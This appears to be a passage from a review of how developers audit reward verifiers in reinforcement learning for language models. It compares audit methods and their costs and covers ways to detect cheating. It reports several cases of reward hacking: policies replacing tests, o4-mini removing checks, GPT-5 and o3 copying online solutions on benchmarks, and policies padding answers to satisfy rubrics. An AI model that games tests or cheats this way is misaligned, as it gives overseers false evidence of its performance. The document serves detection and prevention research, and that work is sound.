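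Sakib and colleagues favour groups with more accepted outputs, the opposite of the low-pass order. They aim instead to estimate the signal of a full audit as precisely as possible. Using fixed records of coding agents' work, without training a model, they found that checking more of those groups reduced the variance of the estimate. A group with many accepted outputs has more rewards that a check could overturn. But when Li and colleagues chose audit probabilities to reduce the variance on Countdown-Code, the best probabilities fell as the number of accepted outputs rose.

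The main reason to use the weighted methods is that they need no assumption about where the hacks are. Low-pass audits don't check the groups with the most passes, so they would miss hacks that had spread there. The group-level method reproduces a full audit on average at any budget. In one LeetCode run, it cut hacking to 0.82% with a 10% budget, and low-pass audits failed at that budget. Low-pass audits don't reproduce a full audit even on average, but their updates vary less, and no group's advantages swing between +0.94 and −5.75.

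In Countdown-Code, both weighted methods reduced hacking to about 2% or less, but they also lowered accuracy. The table compares them with low-pass audits, which had the same 28% budget.

| Method | Late hacking | Lead of low-pass audits in held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted penalties on single outputs | below 1% | 6.1 to 11.8 points |
| Group-level correction, equal probabilities | 0.35–2.19% | 8.0 to 11.5 points |
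| Group-level correction, more audits of low-pass groups (one run) | 0.27% | 1.2 points |
| Full audit with the reflected reward | 0.12% (one run) | −2.1 to +2.2 points |

Low-pass audits did about as well as the full audit with 28% as many checks. The group-level correction is designed to give the same average update as the full audit, so its lower accuracy must come from randomness around that average. Directing more of its audits to low-pass groups recovered most of the loss. However, the 1,498 checks used in that training run don't include the ones used to choose the audit probabilities, for which Li and colleagues checked all 5,250 accepted outputs in 1,000 groups.

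Some of the accuracy gap involves unfinished answers. In one run with the group-level correction, 23.4% of held-out answers had no readable result, nearly always because they reached the length limit. Among readable answers, the model from that run was more accurate than the one trained with low-pass audits. But when Li and colleagues let the cut-off answers continue to twice the length, only 7 of 1,863 were correct. In the other two runs, few answers were cut off, and the models trained with low-pass audits were also at least 10 points more accurate among readable answers.

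On LeetCode, with a budget of one third, the group-level correction suppressed hacking in two of three runs and left a hacking rate of 3.44% in the other. Its held-out accuracy was not detectably different from that of low-pass audits. This is weak evidence that the two methods are equally accurate, because accuracy barely changed even when half the outputs were hacks. The evidence against weighted audits therefore comes from one environment, with three runs per method.

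### Adding a correction to the update

Moya and colleagues, who proved that a verifier's record alone cannot guarantee fewer wrong acceptances without a loss of correct outputs, also designed a way to use audit labels, called projected audit correction. It leaves the rewards unchanged and modifies the model's update. The method uses the errors caught by the audit to estimate which change in the model's parameters would make those errors more likely. It removes the part of this change that would alter the overall acceptance rate, reverses what remains, and adds a step in that direction to the usual update.

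The removal, or projection, ensures that correct outputs gain as much as wrong ones lose. Suppose the verifier's reward alone would raise the acceptance rate by 1 percentage point in a step, 0.6 from wrong outputs and 0.4 from correct ones. If the correction takes 0.64 points from wrong outputs without changing the acceptance rate, correct outputs must gain 0.64. Overall, wrong acceptances then fall by 0.04 points and correct ones rise by 1.04. A weaker correction of 0.5 points would still help, but wrong acceptances would rise by 0.1 points a step. In a simpler test problem, the same correction without the projection initially made both correct and wrong outputs rarer.

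The guarantee assumes that, throughout training, the audits cover every wrong output from the policy that the verifier might accept. A partial audit does not meet this condition, but Moya and colleagues note that it can suffice if a training step that moves the policy away from the audited errors also moves it away from the others. The guarantee also assumes that training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a sample and takes larger steps.

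They tested the correction on their digit-replacement task. Without audits, only 2.2% of test outputs were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when they audited every accepted output, and 95.2% when they audited each one with a probability of 25%. The task fits the coverage assumption unusually well because the prompts offered one shortcut, copying the hint, so an audited error probably resembled most of the unaudited ones. If a policy made many unrelated mistakes, the correction would generalize less well from the audited errors to the rest.

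The method did badly when Li and colleagues tried it on Countdown-Code. The original rule ruined the policy in one step, so they adapted it to their optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into parameter changes. With the adapted version, hacking rose to 64.8%, compared with 15.2% without the projection. They point out that the correction keeps the verifier's reward, so each step still reinforces hacks. The comparison is one run of a modified method to which the original guarantees don't apply. It shows that the correction is hard to transfer to full-scale training of a three-billion-parameter model, but it is little evidence of whether a better implementation would work.

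### Using a trusted verifier on some steps

A simpler scheme is to replace the faulty verifier on some training steps. Egashira and colleagues tried this on their arithmetic task with planted errors. Where those errors had made accuracy level off, using a perfect verifier on one step in ten kept accuracy rising, though more slowly than with a perfect verifier throughout. Where the errors had made accuracy collapse, one step in ten only delayed the collapse slightly, and preventing it took a perfect verifier on every second step.

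In most cases the policy kept producing the pattern that the faulty verifier rewarded, and that verifier's false-positive rate still rose to 100%. The policy had learned to combine the pattern with sound arithmetic, much as the LeetCode models learned to replace the tests in programs that were correct anyway. Every output passed on the faulty verifier's steps, so the policy learned only from the trusted verifier's steps. If a developer went back to using the faulty verifier alone, the policy would already produce outputs that pass it.

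The scheme allocates its checks without regard to where errors are likely, which may be why it needed so many. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that is consistent with this explanation, although it used a different kind of training, in which the reward comes from the policy's own majority vote. True labels for 20% of the problems prevented a collapse when the researchers chose those problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

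### What remains untested

All these experiments used small models, from half a billion to seven billion parameters, and short runs. Moya and colleagues trained for 20 rounds, Li and colleagues for 40 steps and Egashira and colleagues for at most 500. Li and colleagues started their audits after hacking had appeared and did not test whether it would return in longer training. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested any defence against wrong acceptances that a model could exploit during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

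The loopholes were also unusually easy to exploit. In each environment, a single trick works on nearly every problem, so suppressing it brings a large benefit. Correcting natural errors in the verifier may help less, as in Zhang's experiment, where stricter tests barely changed accuracy on new tasks.

Every study assumed that the strong verifier was right. This is reasonable in Countdown-Code, where checking a sum is simple, but Zhang could confirm only about half of the failures on stricter tests as real errors. Under the reflected reward, if the strong verifier wrongly fails the only correct program in a group of 16, that program's advantage falls from +3.75 to −3.75, and low-pass audits check such programs first. Li and colleagues warn that training against a strong verifier with blind spots would push the policy towards those blind spots.

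A developer who uses low-pass audits still needs a separate random audit to estimate the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. Low-pass audits leave many groups unchecked, and the labels they produce have already influenced training.

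## What audits cost and what they miss

Most of the time and money in an audit goes to writing tests, running them, grading outputs and settling disagreements between graders. Tests are cheap to write and run. He et al. paid $0.23 per problem in model fees to generate a suite, so suites for 1,000 problems would cost about $230. Running them takes only computing time. Finding out which failures are real takes far more work. Zhang's extra tests rejected 2,821 rewarded programs, and reading each for ten minutes would have taken 470 hours. Zhang avoided most of that work by writing rules for individual tasks and applying them with a script.

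### The price of human grading

Showing that at most 1% of accepted outputs are wrong takes 299 checks that find no errors. If a grader spends ten minutes on each output, that is about 50 hours of work. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 2,995 such checks, or about 500 hours.

The estimate below adds a trial of the grading rules on 30 outputs, a second grader for every output, and a third person who spends 20 minutes on each disagreement. It assumes the graders disagree on 10% of outputs and everyone earns $100 an hour. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) gives that hourly rate for the experts who wrote and checked GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

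| | 299 checks | 2,995 checks |
|---|---|---|
| Trial of the rules, two graders | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| First grading | 50 hours | 499 hours |
| Second grading | 50 hours | 499 hours |
| Adjudication | 10 hours | 100 hours |
| Total | 120 hours | 1,108 hours |
| Pay | about $12,000 | about $111,000 |

Difficult work takes more than ten minutes to grade. For *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had 48 experts grade more than 1,300 proofs in university mathematics. The grading took over 1,000 hours, or about 45 minutes per proof. That time often includes more than one reading, because two experts graded each problem whenever possible and a third settled disagreements. At the same rate, 299 proofs would take about 225 hours.

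Professional documents can take even longer to grade. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) asked experts from 44 occupations to rank spreadsheets, slide decks and other work produced by models and people. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The study collected nine comparisons per model on each of 220 tasks, which comes to about 2,000 hours of grading per model if graders made each comparison separately.

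These experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time. If graders in the 299-check audit disagreed as often, adjudication would take 29 hours instead of 10. Choosing the better of two documents depends more on taste than deciding whether a program works, so audits of correctness should need less adjudication.

An auditor can save time by having a second person grade only some of the outputs. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), two experts graded more than 40% of the solutions and discussed any where their scores, on a scale from 0 to 7, differed by more than one point. Grading 40% of the outputs twice would cut the 120-hour audit to about 84 hours. The grades for the rest would still contain the first grader's mistakes, but the auditor could estimate how common they are from the outputs graded twice. Grading every output twice is practical for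 a small set. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), two experts each graded all 48 proofs and then settled their disagreements together.

Replacing the graders with a model saves more but can change the result. In the study by Gonzalez and colleagues, Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%. An auditor who relied on that model would have reported fewer than a third as many failures as the experts did.

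### How often to audit

A developer can audit once before training, at intervals during training, or continuously, by sampling a small share of accepted outputs as the policy produces them. The table compares these schedules for a run with 100,000 accepted outputs, assuming one grader spends ten minutes on each output they check.

| Schedule | Checks | Hours | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, before training | 299 | 50 | Misses errors that emerge during training |
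| At ten checkpoints | 2,990 | 498 | Misses changes between checkpoints |
| Continuously, 1% of accepted outputs | about 1,000 | about 167 | Makes few checks in any short period |

An audit before training lets the developer fix the verifier before training uses its rewards. A continuous audit covers the whole run, so it can detect a rise in the error rate during training. In the earlier example, the share of accepted outputs that were wrong rose from 2% to 20% in the last tenth of training. About 100 of the 1,000 checks would fall in that period, and auditors would find about 20 errors in them, compared with two at the old rate.

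Human grades may arrive too late to affect the next update, so correcting rewards during training usually requires an automatic check. Gupta and Joshi report that consulting a small model only when a rule-based checker rejected an answer made each training step 6% longer, and that another combination of rules and a model made training 25.7% longer.

Repeating an audit also raises the risk of false reassurance. A 95% upper bound can be too low 5% of the time, so with ten independent audits the chance that at least one bound is too low can reach 40%. To keep that chance at 5%, the developer would need 528 clean checks at each checkpoint instead of 299.

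Model judges make frequent audits more affordable. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question had a rubric of weighted criteria, such as facts the answer should mention. The verifier, a language model, decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Every 25 training iterations, three leading models from different companies graded answers to 300 test questions against the same rubrics. That takes 900 calls per checkpoint if each judge grades an answer in one call. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a similar audit every 20 steps with a single stronger judge. Both studies treat their judges as better references than the verifier, but not as ground truth.

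Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a cheaper signal that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, had it write ten answers to each question, and calculated how much less probable those answers would be without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, the signal had correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 with the reward from the three judges and peaked within 100 steps of it. A developer could compute the signal often and run a full audit when it stops improving.

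### Errors too rare for the sample

A sample of 299 outputs has only a 26% chance of including an error that occurs once in a thousand outputs. In a run with 100,000 accepted outputs, training would reward that error about 100 times.

Rare errors can have large effects. Before some of their reinforcement-learning runs, Khalifa and colleagues trained six models to imitate example solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating. According to Gupta and Joshi, two of the models began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. An auditor who read 50 of the example solutions would have had a 55% chance of finding no cheating.

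Sampling suspicious outputs more heavily improves the odds of finding a rare error if the error looks unusual. An automatic screen can also examine every output and pass the suspicious ones to people. Finding an error this way proves that it exists, but a screen that flags nothing is weaker evidence that there are no errors, because its miss rate is usually unknown.

### Results that go out of date

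An audit measures the verifier's errors on the outputs of one policy, and those errors can change as the policy improves. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems and judge one another's solutions without an answer key. When Qwen2.5-72B judged mathematics, it accepted 32% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once.

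The weaker models often contradicted themselves, which made their errors easy to spot. The stronger ones tended to make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it.

A judge's false-positive rate can rise while the share of its accepted outputs that are wrong falls. Suppose the judge accepts every right solution, and that the weaker model is right half the time and the stronger one 80% of the time. Out of 1,000 solutions from each model, the judge accepts 160 of the weaker model's 500 wrong solutions (32%) and 166 of the stronger model's 200 (83%). Wrong solutions then make up 24% of those accepted from the weaker model and 17% of those accepted from the stronger one. An auditor who measured both rates on the weaker model has to measure the share again on the stronger one, because neither earlier rate predicts it.

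Zhou and colleagues compared different models rather than one model at different stages of training, and their judge had no reference answer. Consistent reasoning can't change the verdict of a program that only compares final answers with a key. Gupta and Joshi therefore treat it as a hypothesis that checkers that use references show the same decline.

Mahmoud and colleagues audited policies throughout training. At each checkpoint, they took the criteria that the verifier had newly marked as met and measured the weighted share that all three judges rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger verifier, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Each configuration had only one training run, although two larger policies showed the same rise on medical questions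 with GPT-4o-mini.

An audit before training would not have shown when to stop. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations, the policy trained against the weak verifier scored best at step 200. By step 450 it had lost a quarter of its improvement, while the verifier's reward had kept rising.

The early audits did reveal what kinds of errors to expect. The most common error, about a third of the total, was accepting an answer that met only one part of a criterion with several parts. Another was accepting an answer that was on the right topic but did not make the required claim. The mix of errors hardly changed during training or between verifiers, even though the weak verifier made about seven times as many. A language model sorted the errors into these categories, so the stable mix may partly reflect how that model classifies errors. A developer could use an early audit to rewrite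 criteria that combine several requirements, then use later audits to track how often the remaining errors occur.

### Correct outputs that the verifier rejects

An audit of accepted outputs would find no errors in a verifier that accepts only one output in a thousand, always a correct one. But that verifier would be useless for training because it would reject nearly all correct work.

Answer matchers often reject correct answers, and the rate depends on the subject. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers accept 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics but 35% to 58% in general science. One judge without an answer key rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Zhou and colleagues found a likely reason. Judges without a key often solve the problem themselves, get it wrong, and then reject a correct solution that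 disagrees with theirs.

These errors also lower the policy's final performance. In one surveyed study, correcting the wrong rejections raised the average score after training from 51.82 to 54.46.

When a developer responds to an audit by making tests stricter, the verifier accepts fewer wrong outputs but may also reject more correct ones. Another audit of accepted outputs will show only the improvement. To detect wrong rejections, the auditor also has to sample rejected outputs, with a separate audit probability. Hard problems deserve extra checks because a wrong rejection there may remove the only correct example in a group.

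### Right results reached by cheating

An agent can submit a correct result without working it out itself. In 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the records of its own agent evaluations for such cases. One benchmark, Cybench, asks an agent to break into a system or examine files to find a secret string. In three cases GPT-5 found the string in a solution posted online, and o3 did so once. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice looked up a newer version of the software that already contained the fix it was asked to write.

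Results obtained by cheating can pass both held-out tests and human review, as can the copied fixes that METR excluded. Detecting the cheating requires a transcript, which records the agent's messages, commands and their results. CAISI's *Background* defines cheating by the evaluator's intent, so a shortcut counts as cheating even if no written rule forbids it. In training, the same shortcuts would earn a reward and become more likely, as replacing tests did on LeetCode.

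Some cheating leaves a defective result. In one software-security task, agents were supposed to crash a server by exploiting a particular flaw, but GPT-4o crashed it by flooding it with random data. In five of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, o4-mini passed by removing checks from the code or adding special cases for the tests. A person who reviewed 50 of the 498 transcripts at random would have had a 59% chance of seeing none of the five.

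Reading every transcript takes too long for people, and CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* warns that spot checks may miss infrequent cheating. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes an automatic reviewer for the purpose:

1. Staff write a list of known ways to cheat on each benchmark, with examples of what does and does not count.
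2. Three language models read the transcript, the list, the original score and the intended solution.
3. Each model reports any cheating it finds, the relevant messages and its confidence from 1 to 10.
4. The system averages the scores and flags cases with a confidence of at least 5.

CAISI started with reviewers that flagged too much and refined the list by reading their false alarms. The reviewers were considerably more reliable when given the intended solution, because without it they could mistake an unusual but legitimate method for cheating. People then confirmed every reported case of successful cheating. This procedure reduces false alarms, but CAISI acknowledges that it may still miss some cases.

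A separate test suggests that such misses could be common. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) collected 517 coding transcripts, which a language model wrote and software engineers checked. About half contained a reward hack. GPT-5.2, which achieved the 0.63 score mentioned earlier, scored only 0.45 when it read transcripts one at a time. Random guessing would score about 0.5 if transcripts with and without hacks were equally common. The paper describes the 0.63 score as detecting 63% of hacks, but the score combines performance on both kinds of transcript, so it is not the share of hacks caught.

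The transcripts were artificial, and the paper's prompt did not give the models its list of hacks, whereas CAISI's reviewers had detailed lists and solutions. As with human graders, the developer can estimate a reviewer's miss rate by adding known cases to the batch. The developer can also prevent some cheating. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations offline and has made its written rules more precise.

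CAISI found that successful cheating was rare on most of its benchmarks, but attempts were much more common. All 14 models in its Cybench records tried at least once to guess the secret string, and none succeeded. An audit limited to accepted outputs would have missed these attempts. A developer who sees them could learn about a shortcut before the policy starts earning rewards from it.

### Criteria that leave something out

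A verifier can apply its criteria correctly and still reward worse answers if the criteria are incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this with the medical policy trained against their stronger verifier. They had three leading models judge pairs of answers, one from the trained policy and one from the model before this training. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they were given the rubrics, but preferred the earlier model on 78.4% when they were not.

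The judges also rated the answers from 1 to 7. Without the rubrics, they found the trained policy's answers more complete but worse in every other respect.

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

Criteria that rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight. Criteria that required the judge to verify a claim or that penalized unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other group fell slightly. The answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. This pattern is consistent with the policy having learned to add content, but the researchers did not test that explanation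 by training a policy on rebalanced rubrics.

A more accurate verifier reduced the loss in overall quality to less than half of the loss with the weak verifier on medical questions, and to about a fifth on science questions. But the judges without rubrics still preferred the untrained model in all four main runs. The signal based on the policy's own probabilities takes little compute, but it didn't reveal the problem. It kept improving to the end of both runs with the strong verifier because it measures how well the policy has learned the rubric, and a flaw in the rubric doesn't affect it.

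Language models made all these judgements. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with human experts only on individual criteria, so people might not share the judges' overall preferences. But the reversal appeared when the same judges worked with and without the rubrics, so differences between judges can't explain it.

An auditor who gives graders only the verifier's criteria will repeat this error, however careful the graders are. Asking for two separate judgements is better: whether the output meets the stated criteria, and whether it does what the user needed. Failures on the criteria call for a better verifier, while outputs that meet the criteria but don't do what the user needed call for better criteria. The second judgement takes extra time and graders are more likely to disagree on it, so the auditor may want it for only part of the sample.

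### Audit sets that wear out

An audit set becomes less informative each time a developer acts on its results, because it no longer represents the tasks outside it. Suppose an audit of 200 tasks finds 20 with tests that accept wrong programs, and the developer repairs those 20. A second audit of the same tasks will find no errors, but the error rate on the other tasks will still be about 10%.

A study cited by Gupta and Joshi shows this effect with model judges. Researchers searched for short strings that made the judges accept wrong answers, then trained the judges to resist them. This training prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused in earlier runs. But a new search found other strings that made the retrained judges accept between 8.75% and 31% of wrong answers. Testing only the original strings would have suggested that the judges were safe.

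An audit becomes unreliable faster if training uses its grades as part of the reward. Choosing among models by their audit scores causes a milder version of this problem, as in the earlier example with 20 versions of a model.

Public test sets can become less useful as held-out tests even if the developer never deliberately uses them. Given the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the text of 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The Qwen model had probably seen many of them in training. CAISI suggests that evaluators publish a representative part of a benchmark and keep the rest private.

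The simplest remedy is to draw a new random sample for each audit. If the developer has repaired 20 of 10,000 tasks, those tasks will make up, on average, only 0.2% of a new sample. The tasks should be new as well as the outputs, because new answers to a repaired task are still graded by the repaired tests. Where new tasks are expensive, an auditor can change the names or numbers in old ones, as in the train puzzles and VeRA. This exposes memorized answers but may leave a deeper flaw in the task unchanged.

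The auditor can rotate held-out sets by preparing several and using a different one at each checkpoint. Once a set has led to a repair, it should move into the development tests, where it can still reveal whether an old error has returned. The test authors, graders or judges should also change, because a policy that has learned to satisfy a particular judge will do so on new tasks too.

For the final measurement, the developer needs a set that has not been used for training, repairs or choosing the model. If the developer changes the verifier because of the result and trains again, they need a new set to measure the next model.
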